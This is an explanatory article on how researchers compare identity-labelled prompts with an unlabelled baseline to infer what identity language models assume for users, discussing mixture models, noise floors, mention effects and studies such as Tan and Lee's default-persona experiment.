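# Comparing labelled identity prompts with an unlabelled baseline to detect default assumptions in language models

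## The comparison, its parts and where it comes from

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually have very little information about the people they answer. To find out what sort of person a model assumes its user is, researchers often send several versions of the same request, one with no statement of identity and the others with one added ("I'm Muslim", "I'm an immigrant"), and look at how much the replies differ. If a statement hardly changes the reply, many of them conclude that the model was already treating the user as that sort of person. An identity that a model treats a person as having when nobody has stated one is a *default assumption*. The term describes a pattern in the replies and need not imply anything like a belief.

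*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a high-school student who asks a chatbot which universities to consider. If the student does not mention race, the chatbot suggests prestigious institutions that historically admitted mostly white students. If the student adds "I am Black" to the otherwise identical request, the chatbot suggests historically Black colleges and universities, which are US institutions founded to educate Black Americans.

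The mechanism behind the change is ordinary. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the whole prompt and whatever it has written so far, and then picks one, usually with some randomness. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y* made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the steps:

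P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

The same prompt can therefore produce different replies on different runs, so a sound comparison is between distributions of replies. The formula also has no empty slot for race. A prompt that omits race is another prompt with its own distribution, so omitting the label is itself a condition of the experiment. The remaining words can still carry a *cue*, meaning any sign of identity, whether the user states it or a name, dialect or interest implies it. Kantharuban and colleagues wrote their requests without a stated race in Standard American English, because most speakers of other dialects can switch into it. That is a reasonable choice, but Standard American English is also a dialect and so can itself be a cue.

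The distribution reflects different things depending on how the model was trained. A *base model* has learned only to continue text, so its output follows what tends to come after similar words in its training data. Given the student's question, it may continue with an answer from a web forum, or with three more questions from other students. An *instruction-tuned model* has had further training to follow requests, typically on sample answers and on human judgements of which answer is better. This training can change how the model responds to a stated identity. For instance, developers might train it to give everyone the same tax advice. If a label barely changes an instruction-tuned model's answers, the reason may be that the model was trained to treat people alike, but the size of the effect alone cannot show whether this is the reason. Consumer chatbots are instruction-tuned, so this ambiguity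 affects most of the audits.

### The parts of the design

The *request* is whatever stays fixed: the question, the details that go with it, the instructions about format. To it the researcher adds an *identity label*, words that state a person's group. The *unlabelled baseline* is the same prompt with no identity stated, together with the replies it produces. Last comes a *measure of difference*, which turns each pair of conditions into a number. If *q* is the request and *g* a label, the quantity of interest is

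D(*g*) = distance between P(· | *q*) and P(· | *q* with *g*),

and the *nearest label* is the one for which D is smallest.

The result depends on how the researcher measures "distance". For the student's question, Kantharuban and colleagues looked up the share of students at each recommended university who belong to the user's racial group, and averaged it over the list. This measure shows the direction of a difference, because the share can go up or down. Free text needs a different measure. In *CoMPosT*, a study of how language models imitate members of social groups, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) generated 100 replies with a group named and 100 without, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Accuracy near 50 per cent, the level expected by chance, would mean that the label had left no trace the classifier could find. This method can detect differences nobody thought to look for,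 but it measures only their size, not whether the labelled group was treated better or worse. The two measures can also give different results. If a chatbot mentioned a student's background in every paragraph but still recommended the same ten universities, the classifier would easily separate the replies, while the enrolment figures would show no difference.

### Whose identity the label states

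"Black" can enter a prompt in several ways, and they do not all test the same thing.

In the university example, the label describes the *user*. Without the label, the model answers someone whose race is unstated, and any default assumption it makes is about that person. This is the only arrangement that directly concerns who the model assumes its user is.

Many experiments instead attach the label to a character the model is asked to play. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 papers and found the role assigned directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), described in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") or built up through a mock interview. In tests on five instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, both the format and the choice between naming the group and hinting at it with a surname affected how stereotyped the results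 were. Such prompts show how a model portrays a group, but they don't suit an unlabelled baseline well, because an instruction-tuned model given no role already has the role of an AI assistant. Lutz and colleagues had to discard replies in which the model dropped its persona and answered as an AI assistant.

The label may also describe a *third person*, such as a patient in a case summary or an applicant whose CV the model is to rank. The unlabelled version then shows how the model fills in missing details about that person, which can matter a great deal to the patient. The label gives no information about the user, who is a doctor or recruiter in these examples, and a model could in principle treat unlabelled patients as men and its users as women. The two categories overlap when people ask about themselves. For example, "I'm a 60-year-old woman and my chest hurts" describes both the user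 and the patient.

### What the unlabelled baseline adds

Most audits of discrimination, whether by people or machines, compare one group with another. The classic form is the paired test. As the economist Stephen Ross describes it, two testers, one white and one from a minority, make the same enquiry, for example about renting a flat, and are alike in every respect relevant to the transaction. The US housing department (HUD) began the first national audit of this kind in 1977 and lists further national studies from 1989, 2000 and 2012. A written prompt can easily leave race unstated, which is impossible when a tester visits a letting office in person, because the tester's race is visible.

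The gain is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose a model scores job applications, and the same application averages 70 with label A and 60 with label B. Write *m* for the average score and *m*₀ for the average with no label. Then

*m*ᴬ − *m*ᴮ = (*m*ᴬ − *m*₀) − (*m*ᴮ − *m*₀).

The paired audit yields only the left-hand side, a gap of 10 points, which could come from different problems that need different fixes. If the unlabelled application also scores 60, label A raises the score and B is treated as usual. If it scores 70, label B lowers the score. If it scores 75, both labels lower the score, B more than A, which suggests that stating any identity may do harm.

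Economists used this design to study human examiners well before anyone used it on chatbots. In *Endophilia or Exophobia*, Feld, Salamanca and Hamermesh criticised research on discrimination for almost always treating the majority's outcome as the norm, when a gap might equally come from favouring the majority. In June 2012, they had invigilators at Maastricht University put yellow sheets on the desks in the first three rows of each exam block, telling those students to write an ID number and no name. Across 1,495 exams, graders who could see names favoured students of their own nationality but did not mark other nationalities down. They neither favoured their own gender nor penalised the other. Without the unnamed exams, comparing the two groups would have shown the nationality gap but not whether it came from favouring one group or penalising the other.

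Feld and colleagues call the nameless exams a "neutral baseline". Because seating was random, any difference from that baseline can be attributed to the name. But a grader may still picture a particular kind of student when a script has no name, since about half the school's students were German and handwriting may give away gender. People who look for default assumptions in language models start from the same doubt. They use the unlabelled arm as a reference point, but suspect that the model assumes an identity even when none is given.

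### Markedness and the default person

Linguists have had terms for that suspicion since the 1930s. In 1939, Nikolai Trubetzkoy called one member of certain pairs of speech sounds *marked* because it has a feature that the other, *unmarked* member lacks. For example, *b* is voiced and *p* is not. Roman Jakobson extended the idea to grammar and meaning. In his account, as described in Bybee's *Markedness* (2010), the unmarked member can signal either that the feature is irrelevant or that the opposite of the marked member is meant. "Poet" can refer to someone of either sex, but it means a man when contrasted with "poetess", which always means a woman. The university question has the same ambiguity. A reply to a student of unstated race might leave race open or might be written for a white student, and the wording doesn't show which.

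Later writers extended the terms to social groups. They called a category marked if people name it explicitly, and unmarked if people take it for granted and leave it unsaid, as when American texts mention a person's race mainly if the person is not white. Bybee objects that "unmarked" has come to mean little more than normal, frequent or expected, and that something can be one of these without being the others. For example, women are about half of humanity, so the number of men cannot by itself explain a male default.

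Psychologists have run a similar comparison on people. An opinion piece in the NZ Herald describes an experiment from the late 1960s in which mental health clinicians rated a healthy man, a healthy woman and a healthy adult, "sex unspecified", on the same scales. Their ratings of the unspecified adult were close to those of the man. *Gender stereotypes and mental health revisited* reports a later study of 75 student nurses, 89 per cent of them women. Their descriptions of the three were similar, and the unspecified adult had more in common with the woman. The nearest label apparently depends on who is answering, which is a reason not to assume that a result from one language model holds for another.

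Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, found that people use words such as "person" and "humanity" more like "man" and "he" than like "woman" and "she". They compared word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode the contexts a word appears in, from a web corpus of more than 630 billion words. The effect was moderate (0.47 standard deviations, against 1.24 for the association of science with men and the arts with women in earlier work). Language models learn from similar web text, so a similar bias in them would not be surprising.

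The first studies to look for default assumptions about people in modern AI systems used images. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image. They reversed the comparison by having the photograph supply the identity while CLIP ranked "a photo of a person" against captions that named a race. The plain caption came first for 47.9 per cent of White faces and for less than 17 per cent of every other group. It also came first more often for men (26.7 per cent) than for women (15.2 per cent). A caption naming a race still came first for slightly more than half of the White faces, so "default" here means less often labelled. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeated the race test on three sets of faces, and the plain caption came first for 51, 54 and 33 per cent of the White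 faces.

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, arrange the parts of the comparison in the order that later text studies use. They had the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw 50 pictures of "a person" and 50 for each of a long list of labelled people. For each label, they averaged the similarity between every unlabelled picture and every labelled one, where 1 means identical. By continent, the closest labels were Europe (0.71) and North America (0.68), well above Africa (0.43) and Asia (0.41). By gender, the order was man (0.64), woman (0.59), nonbinary person (0.41). The continental gap is convincing, but the ranking of man above woman deserves less weight because the gap is only 0.05 and the similarity scores came from CLIP, which itself leans male.

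An image generator's default assumptions about people are visible in its pictures. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) used only unlabelled prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", to generate 3,200 pictures with two commercial systems, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. More than 96 per cent of the pictures showed white people. Gemini produced more women than men, and GPT produced more men than women. Text such as a list of universities doesn't show whom the model assumed it was writing for, so this has to be inferred by comparing the list with those written for people whose identity the prompt stated.

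Early work on text did not always include an unlabelled baseline. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play characters ("Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself."). They collected 90 self-descriptions per group from each model and identified the words that distinguished each group's descriptions from those of White people and of men. They chose White and man as the unmarked groups based on earlier research, so their results show how the descriptions differ but not which group is the default. *CoMPosT*, from the same year, added prompts that named no group and had the model answer as a "person" or a "user". It warned that these words are not true defaults, since English speakers often conflate "person" and "man". *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) also uses an unlabelled baseline, measuring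 how much more an automatic prompt rewriter elaborates an English prompt when it names a country than when it names none. The prompt without a country is the default by definition, whichever country its output resembles.

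## What closeness to the unlabelled reply implies

Few studies spell out the step from "this label changes little" to "the model had assumed it". Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, do. They had five instruction-tuned models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, write what a character called Blake would say to a character called Alex. They measured how far each demographic label moved the reply from a version with no labels, and from the labels that moved it least they "infer the default persona". The labels described the two characters and not the user, but the reasoning is the same in studies of users. It rests on three claims:

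1. When a prompt leaves an identity out, the model fills one in.
2. The reply to a labelled prompt shows how the model treats a person of that identity, whether the prompt states the identity or the model fills it in.
3. The nearest label is therefore the identity that the model filled in.

The opening claim can fail in two ways. The model may assume no identity and write a reply that would suit anyone. Or it may have no single default and write some unlabelled replies for one sort of person and some for another.

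### Unlabelled replies as a blend

The idea that there are several defaults at once is the *mixture reading*. As a formula:

p(reply | no label) = sum over groups *g* of *w*(*g*) × p(reply | label *g*)

The weights *w*(*g*) add up to 1, and each is the share of unlabelled replies that the model in effect writes for that group. If the model assumes a single default group, that group's weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

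The formula has a precedent in work that uses language models to imitate survey respondents, where the identity belongs to the simulated respondent. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, studied GPT-3, a base model from 2020. They treated the probability it assigned to a vote as a sum over "backstories", short first-person descriptions of a voter, each weighted by how likely GPT-3 was to produce it. They worried that these weights reflect who writes on the internet rather than who votes, so they instead used backstories taken from respondents to a national US election survey. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025) uses a similar sum but learns the weights from data.

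Here is an invented example. A chatbot answers "yes" to some request 60 per cent of the time when the user states identity A, 20 per cent when the user states B, and 50 per cent when the user states neither. If A and B are the only groups, then *w* × 60 + (1 − *w*) × 20 = 50, which makes the weight on A 0.75. In general:

*w* = (baseline − B) / (A − B)

Suppose the baseline is instead 70 per cent. The formula then gives a weight of 1.25, which is impossible, so no blend of A and B can produce that baseline. Yet A is the nearest label in both cases, at the same distance of 10 points. Someone who looked only at distances would draw the same conclusion from both results, although only the first is consistent with the mixture reading.

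The estimate is also fragile. If A gave 52 per cent and B 48, an error of 2 points in the baseline would move the weight by 0.5. With three groups, a single yes/no question supplies one equation for two unknown weights, so many combinations fit equally well. Asking more questions helps only if the weights stay the same across questions. There is little reason to expect that, because questions about prostate screening and period pain, for example, carry quite different cues.

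The formula is the law of total probability, which any consistent set of probabilities satisfies. A language model's replies may not satisfy it, because the model computes its replies to the labelled and unlabelled prompts separately and nothing in the computation forces them to agree. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models against the same law, using problems such as judging a report from a news source whose track record shows it to be careful or careless. Each model gave a probability directly and then, in separate calls, gave the probabilities needed to calculate the same number using the law. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and calculated values differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. The law can therefore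 hold fairly well in a strong model, but none of the problems concerned a user's identity, so whether it holds for default assumptions is an open question.

Potash asked for probabilities, whereas most comparisons of labelled prompts count replies, and the two methods can give different results. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose between two options with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. It chose the same option in all 200 runs, but when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70 and 30. Three base models came closer to their targets, on average, than their instruction-tuned versions, though they were not reliable either.

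These prompts stated the target outright, so we can only guess that an unstated blend of identities would collapse to one in the same way. If it does, a model that leans 70 to 30 towards A could write every unlabelled reply for A, and a researcher would calculate a weight of 1 for A. In practice, users would see a single default, but anyone trying to change it would be working against a much weaker lean than the replies suggest.

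### When the nearest label is a middle category

Suppose the mixture formula does hold exactly. The nearest label still need not carry the largest weight. This follows from the formula by subtraction and is an argument, not an experimental result. If D is a difference between percentages, then

D(*g*) = (1 − *w*(*g*)) × difference between the replies under *g* and the blend of replies under all the other labels.

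So a label can be near the baseline because its weight is large, or because the model treats that group much like the average of the other groups. With only two groups, the difference on the right is the same for both, so the nearest label always has more weight, and we can infer weight from closeness. With three or more groups, that inference can fail badly.

Suppose a model answers "yes" 20 per cent of the time when the user is labelled "young", 50 per cent for "middle-aged", 80 per cent for "old", and 50 per cent with no label. The nearest label to the baseline is "middle-aged", at a distance of zero. That fits a model that replies as if every unlabelled user were middle-aged. It fits equally well a model that replies as if the user were young half the time and old the other half. It also fits a model that ignores age when no label is given and happens to answer "yes" 50 per cent of the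 time.

In Tan and Lee's study, the labels closest to the unlabelled baseline included middle-aged, centrist and average-looking, each of which lies between two extremes on its scale. This pattern would appear if the model assumed a middle-aged, centrist, average-looking person by default, but it would also appear if the model made no assumption.

A percentage of yes answers can't distinguish these possibilities, but graded answers or free text sometimes can. An even blend of young and old should produce two clusters of replies, with a gap where the middle-aged replies would be. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) describes a case in which four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was on a five-point scale. The men all chose the second or third point. Two of the women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups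 have the same average, so Occhipinti and colleagues compare whole distributions. They calculate how much of one distribution would have to move, and by how many scale points, to turn it into the other.

Two clusters would be good evidence of a blend. An assumed middle-aged user is harder to tell from no assumption, because both produce a single cluster in the middle. The evidence would have to come from content, such as an unprompted remark about teenage children. Another option is to tell the model that the identity is open. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated texts for politeness and offensiveness. One version of the baseline assigned no role, and the other began by telling the model that it was "a person of any gender, any race, any age". The two behaved similarly, as expected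 if the ordinary baseline leaves identity open, though the words "any age" may be too vague to override an assumption.

### Other reasons for a small difference

People who ask for a recipe rarely mention that they are able-bodied. A model trained on what people write has therefore seen few examples of how a reply to "I'm able-bodied" should differ, and may reply much as it would without the label. The label then changes little because it is uninformative, whatever the model assumes about the user. This applies most to unmarked identities, which are also the most likely defaults, so it is hard to tell whether a reply close to the unlabelled one reflects a default assumption or an uninformative label.

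A label's rarity can also have the opposite effect. Someone who writes "as a white man" is often about to say something about race or gender. A model that has learned this pattern might change its reply a lot in response to the label, even if it had already assumed the user was a white man. The reply closest to the unlabelled one would then come from a different label. Both explanations are conjectures about training text.

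The *mention effect* is a change in the reply caused by stating any personal fact. It threatens the second claim in the inference because it would make a labelled reply differ from the one the model writes when it assumes the same identity without being told. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found signs of something like it in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 questions from US users about health, salaries and the law. For each question, they calculated how far a cue to the user's race moved the answer from the baseline, then correlated these shifts across questions. The correlation between shifts for Black and White users was about 0.98 when race was signalled in the same way for both, or 0.89 when the prompt stated race outright. For users of the same race signalled in different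 ways, such as by a name and by earlier conversations, it was about 0.66.

Both shifts in each pair are calculated by subtracting the same baseline, which alone raises the correlation. But the correlation between different kinds of cue is far lower even though those shifts also share a baseline, so the shared baseline can't explain most of the pattern. Some of it may be due to format, since Tonneau and colleagues put names and stated identities in a bracketed "memory" note above the question rather than in the user's own words.

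Occhipinti and colleagues found that different identity labels moved ratings in the same direction in some of their results but not in others. They tested 23 open-weight models, using the label to describe the rater the model was to play. When instruction-tuned models rated the politeness of emails, every race and gender label in the reported results raised the ratings. That includes "Asian", although the real Asian raters gave lower ratings than average. For offensiveness, "Black" raised the ratings by 0.080 on a scale from 0 to 1 and "White" lowered them by 0.026, so the particular group clearly mattered there.

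An effect shared by all the labels can reverse the conclusion. The chatbot in the earlier example answers "yes" 60 per cent of the time for A, 20 per cent for B and 50 per cent with no label. If stating any identity lowers the rate by 15 points, the rates without that effect would be 75 per cent for A and 35 per cent for B, and the weight on A would be (50 − 35) / (75 − 35) = 0.375. Most of the weight would then be on B, even though A's observed rate is nearest to the unlabelled one. This problem may be smaller in free text. If every labelled reply just gains a sentence acknowledging the label, all the distances grow by about the same amount and their order stays the same.

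Researchers can estimate the mention effect with a placebo label such as a house number, but the placebo may miss part of that effect. Young and Matthews (2026), who use labels to describe patients in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, point out that developers train models to respond carefully to attributes such as race. A stated race may therefore prompt a guarded reply that a name, and presumably a house number, would not.

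### The noise floor

A small difference between labelled and unlabelled replies may also be noise. The *noise floor* is how much replies vary when an identical prompt is run repeatedly. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it for an AI agent that makes a series of decisions about a patient. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each without changing the wording. The agent's decision differed in 8.7 per cent of the pairs of runs, ranging from 2.2 per cent for sending the patient to intensive care to 17.9 per cent for urging caution with a controlled drug. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent. If adding a label changes 8 per cent of decisions and rerunning the same prompt changes 9 per cent, the changes can't be attributed to the label. Young and Matthews note that audits rarely make this comparison.

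If a model answers a yes/no question "yes" with probability *p*, two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is the noise floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that when a label shifts *p* by δ, the expected rate of disagreement between labelled and unlabelled answers is the average of the two prompts' noise floors plus δ². A shift of 10 percentage points adds only 1 percentage point to the disagreement rate. A disagreement rate inside the noise floor is therefore not evidence that the label has no effect.

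Their formula can make the wrong label look nearest to the unlabelled prompt. Suppose the unlabelled prompt gives "yes" 70 per cent of the time. A label that also gives "yes" 70 per cent of the time will disagree with it in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of pairs. A label that gives "yes" 95 per cent of the time will disagree in only 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 32 per cent. Counting changed answers therefore makes the second label look nearer, even though the first leaves the rate of "yes" unchanged.

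Comparing rates avoids this error, but estimating a rate takes many runs. At a true rate of 50 per cent, 20 runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 11 points, more than the 10-point gap between A and the baseline in the example above. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) runs its prompt without a user profile 20 times per model and keeps the most common answer to each survey question. That answer is fairly stable, but it doesn't show whether the runs split 60–40 or all agreed, which is the difference that matters for the mixture reading. Averaging over many items reduces the noise. When *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) repeated its baselines, the average rates moved by 1.1 percentage points on dilemmas about whom to treat first and by 1.7 on a set of questions about social bias. A label effect of 15 points in that setting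 would be hard to dismiss, but an effect of 1 point would be no larger than the variation between repeated baselines.

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions in this table are deductions from the explanations and not results.

| Why the label changes little | What the data should look like |
|---|---|
| The model had assumed that identity | Where the identity matters to the request, unlabelled replies already contain advice specific to that group |
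| Unlabelled replies are a blend, and this group is typical of it | Rates stay between the labelled extremes, and graded or free-text replies fall into clusters that match different labels |
| The unlabelled reply considers no identity | Unlabelled replies stay general even where identity matters, and the nearest label adds specifics |
| People seldom volunteer the label | Replies stay general with or without the label, even where the identity matters |
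| A mention effect offsets the label's own effect | Irrelevant personal facts push the reply in the same direction as the labels do |
| The difference is below the noise floor | A rerun of the experiment produces a different nearest label |

Several of these can be true at once. Requests are most useful when the right answer depends on identity, because the reply then has to reflect an assumption about it. Many audits instead choose requests where identity should make no difference. That suits a test for discrimination, but the unlabelled reply then gives little evidence of which identity the model assumed.

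### Four meanings of "default"

Part of the disagreement over defaults is about what the word means. Schäfer and colleagues looked for the default persona of two models in two ways. When they compared the models' unlabelled ratings with those of human annotators, both models were about 0.2 points further from Black annotators than from White ones on a five-point scale of offensiveness. When they instead assigned each model an annotator's profile and measured how much its ratings changed, the race in the profile made little difference. GPT-4o's ratings moved by 0.22 points for Black profiles and 0.18 for White ones, and Claude's by 0.15 and 0.16. Each profile stated five attributes, which makes the effect of any one of them hard to isolate. Schäfer and colleagues see no contradiction between the results, because the two tests use "distinct interpretations of the default persona". They concluded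 that neither model has a clear default persona.

The term "default assumption" is used for at least four things. In the strict sense, it means an identity that the model assumes for its user, as when someone asks what to wear to a wedding and the reply recommends a suit and tie. It is also used for the group whose views the output resembles, which only a comparison with real people can establish. Occhipinti and colleagues found that unlabelled ratings came closest to those of White, college-educated raters, but a model could learn graduates' opinions from its training text without assuming anything about who is asking.

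"Default" can also mean the group that an untailored reply serves best. If a chatbot describes a rash as red because its medical sources do, the description helps people with pale skin most, since redness is easier to see on them. Finally, the word can mean a generic reply meant for no one in particular, such as advice to see a doctor if the rash spreads.

The rash example shows why it matters which of these a study has found. Adding "I have pale skin" to the prompt would probably change the reply very little, and adding "I have dark skin" would probably change it more, so pale skin would be the nearest label. This would be true whether the chatbot assumed the user had pale skin or repeated a textbook description without assuming anything about the user. People with dark skin get the worse answer in both cases, but the remedies differ. Training the chatbot not to guess its users' identities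 would not correct a textbook description, which needs a sentence on how the rash looks on darker skin.

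## Experiments that measure which label changes the reply least

Tan and Lee ran a larger search than most for the labels that change the reply least. They tested GPT-4o mini and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral 0.3). First they had GPT-4o write 100 short scenes, ten for each of ten settings such as hiring, healthcare and housing. In each scene, Alex needs an answer from Blake, played by the model. In half the scenes, Blake has power over Alex, for example as the loan officer who decides on Alex's application.

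Every version of the prompt gives both characters a personality trait. The unlabelled prompt might describe Blake as meticulous and risk-averse, and a labelled prompt adds that Blake is Hispanic. Alex then gets a label from the same category, in this case race. Tan and Lee count nine categories and 112 pairings of labels. Their table lists only eight categories, which yield 111 pairings, so the 112th is presumably the prompt with no labels.

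### Cosine distance

To compare two replies, Tan and Lee ran each through an embedding model, a neural network that turns a passage into a list of numbers (here 768) reflecting its meaning. Each list can be pictured as an arrow. If **e** is the arrow for a labelled reply and **e**₀ the arrow for the unlabelled one, the cosine distance between them is

C = 1 − (**e** · **e**₀) / (|**e**| × |**e**₀|)

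Cosine distance treats each list of numbers as an arrow and equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The cosine is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the lists, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. The distance is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04.

Two of GPT-4o mini's replies illustrate the scale of these distances. Alex, who has a weak immune system, asks Blake, a nurse, for a scarce vaccine ahead of the queue. In the unlabelled reply, Blake keeps to the protocol but offers to look for a way to speed things up. Labelling Alex as Middle Eastern and Blake as Hispanic changes only a few words, and the distance from the unlabelled reply is 0.018. The distance is 0.444 when Alex is a centrist and Blake a conservative, because Blake no longer makes the offer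 and Alex has to wait in line.

Tan and Lee averaged the distances over the 100 scenes and looked for the pairing with the lowest average in each category.

| Category | Nearest label for Blake, whom the model plays | Nearest label for Alex, whom Blake addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | able-bodied (5 of 5 models) | able-bodied (5 of 5) |
| Age | middle-aged (4 of 5) | middle-aged (3 of 4) |
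| Nationality | native-born (4 of 5) | native-born (4 of 4) |
| Religion | atheist (4 of 5) | mixed |
| Race | Caucasian (3 of 5) | Caucasian (3 of 3) |
| Politics | centrist (3 of 5) | centrist (2 of 3) |
| Appearance | average-looking (3 of 5) | average-looking (3 of 3) |
| Gender | male (2 of 5), female (2 of 5) | male (4 of 4) |

The counts for Alex cover only the models in which Blake had the label shown.

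Tan and Lee's abstract summarises these results as a default persona of "middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, Caucasian, atheistic males with centrist views". "Males" is wrong for the character the model played, because male and female tied at two models each. The word may come from the results for Alex. The abstract also combines labels that were tested separately, since each prompt gave labels from only one category.

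### How far the counts can be trusted

Some of these counts would be common even if each of the five models ranked the labels at random. In a category with three labels, the chance that some label comes first in at least three models would be 63 per cent. It would be 14 per cent for at least four models and about 1 per cent for all five. With five labels, as for race and religion, the chances would be 29 per cent for at least three models and 3 per cent for at least four. The results for centrist and average-looking could therefore easily be due to luck, but those for able-bodied and atheist are hard to attribute to it.

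Tan and Lee say little about the size of the gaps, but their appendix allows an estimate. GPT-4o mini's average distance from the unlabelled reply ranged from 0.096 for race to 0.116 for disability, and the distances for the pairings within a category had a standard deviation of only about 0.01. For Gemma 2, the averages ranged from 0.162 to 0.190, with a spread of about 0.02. Most of the change from the unlabelled reply was therefore common to all the labels. This casts some doubt on the claim, since a label that matched what the model had already assumed should leave the reply almost unchanged.

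The common movement could be a mention effect or an accident of how the models produced their text. Tan and Lee ran each prompt once at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. An extra word in the prompt can change an early choice between two almost equally probable tokens, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different opening. If such accidents made the distance in a single scene vary by 0.07, averages over 50 scenes would have a spread of 0.07/√50, or about 0.01. Tan and Lee calculated their spreads over 50 scenes at a time, so variation of that size would account for all of GPT-4o mini's spread.

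The noise floor is probably a smaller problem. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) had a model write five stories from each of 36 prompts and found an average cosine distance of about 0.01 between repeats. Noise that small would nearly vanish in an average over 100 scenes. But repeating the same prompt doesn't show how much a reply varies when the prompt gains an irrelevant word, which is the concern here. Tan and Lee could have measured that with a placebo label ("Blake is a left-handed person who is meticulous"), but they did not include one.

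Temperature 0 could also make a blend look like a single firm default, since it hides the less probable replies.

### What the scenes already imply

The unlabelled prompts still contained cues about identity. Blake appears as a department head, a senior loan officer and a highly regarded spinal specialist, and people in such jobs are often middle-aged. If adding "middle-aged" changes the reply little in those scenes, the model may have inferred Blake's age from the job, as most human readers would. That inference is an assumption, but it is weak evidence of what the model assumes when a prompt gives no cues. Tan and Lee chose the names Alex and Blake because either sex can have them, but the names are familiar in English-speaking countries and may suggest someone born in one.

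"Atheist" probably came out nearest to the baseline because a scene about a property manager gives nobody a reason to mention religion, rather than because the model assumes Blake is an atheist. Atheists are a minority in most countries, so "atheist" would be an odd default. When the label was "Buddhist", GPT-4o mini had Blake propose "a mindful approach" to comparing companies. Atheism has no such stock phrases, so an atheist Blake sounds much like a Blake whose religion nobody has mentioned. "Able-bodied" may have come out nearest for the same reason. "Middle-aged", "centrist" and "average-looking" are all middle categories, which can be nearest even if the model doesn't assume them.

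Alex is more like a chatbot's user than Blake is, because the model addresses its words to Alex. But Blake's label influenced the replies more than Alex's did, so the experiment is better evidence of how these models play a part than of how they treat the person they are talking to.

### Which labels improve the reply

Tan and Lee also measured quality, using a win rate. They gave GPT-4o mini the labelled and unlabelled replies side by side and asked which was more helpful, honest and harmless to Alex. A labelled reply scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and they averaged the scores over both orders of presentation.

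If a label added no information, replies to the labelled prompt should win about half the time against the unlabelled baseline. Tan and Lee mostly report rankings, which makes this hard to check. A male Blake answering a male Alex had the lowest win rate of the gender pairings in all five models, and an atheist Blake had the lowest of the religious pairings. These low rankings don't rule out a male, atheist default. In Gemma 2, the religious pairings averaged 60 per cent, so an atheist Blake could rank last and still win close to half the time.

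The spread in win rates between pairings was larger in all five models when Blake had power over Alex. For GPT-4o mini, it rose from 0.052 to 0.080. The spread in cosine distance also rose in every model except Qwen 2.

The judge is a weak point because GPT-4o mini saw the characters' labels while comparing the replies, and could have rated the same reply differently depending on who was supposed to be speaking. Three student volunteers also judged 100 pairs. Their agreement with GPT-4o mini was moderate, averaging 0.447 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The volunteers agreed even less with one another (0.340 on a related measure). People evidently differ a good deal about which of two such replies is better, so no automatic judge could match them all.

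### An earlier test on poems and stories

Kumar, Yunusov and Emami (2024) used the same distance formula and embedding model slightly earlier than Tan and Lee, in *Subtle Biases Need Subtler Measures*. They called the label nearest the baseline the identity a model considers most "normal". They tested GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Mixtral, all from 2023, on 12 kinds of creative writing with 30 themes each. The label described the writer the model was asked to play. For instance, they told the model that it had an inherent comprehension of being Black and asked it not to make this the theme.

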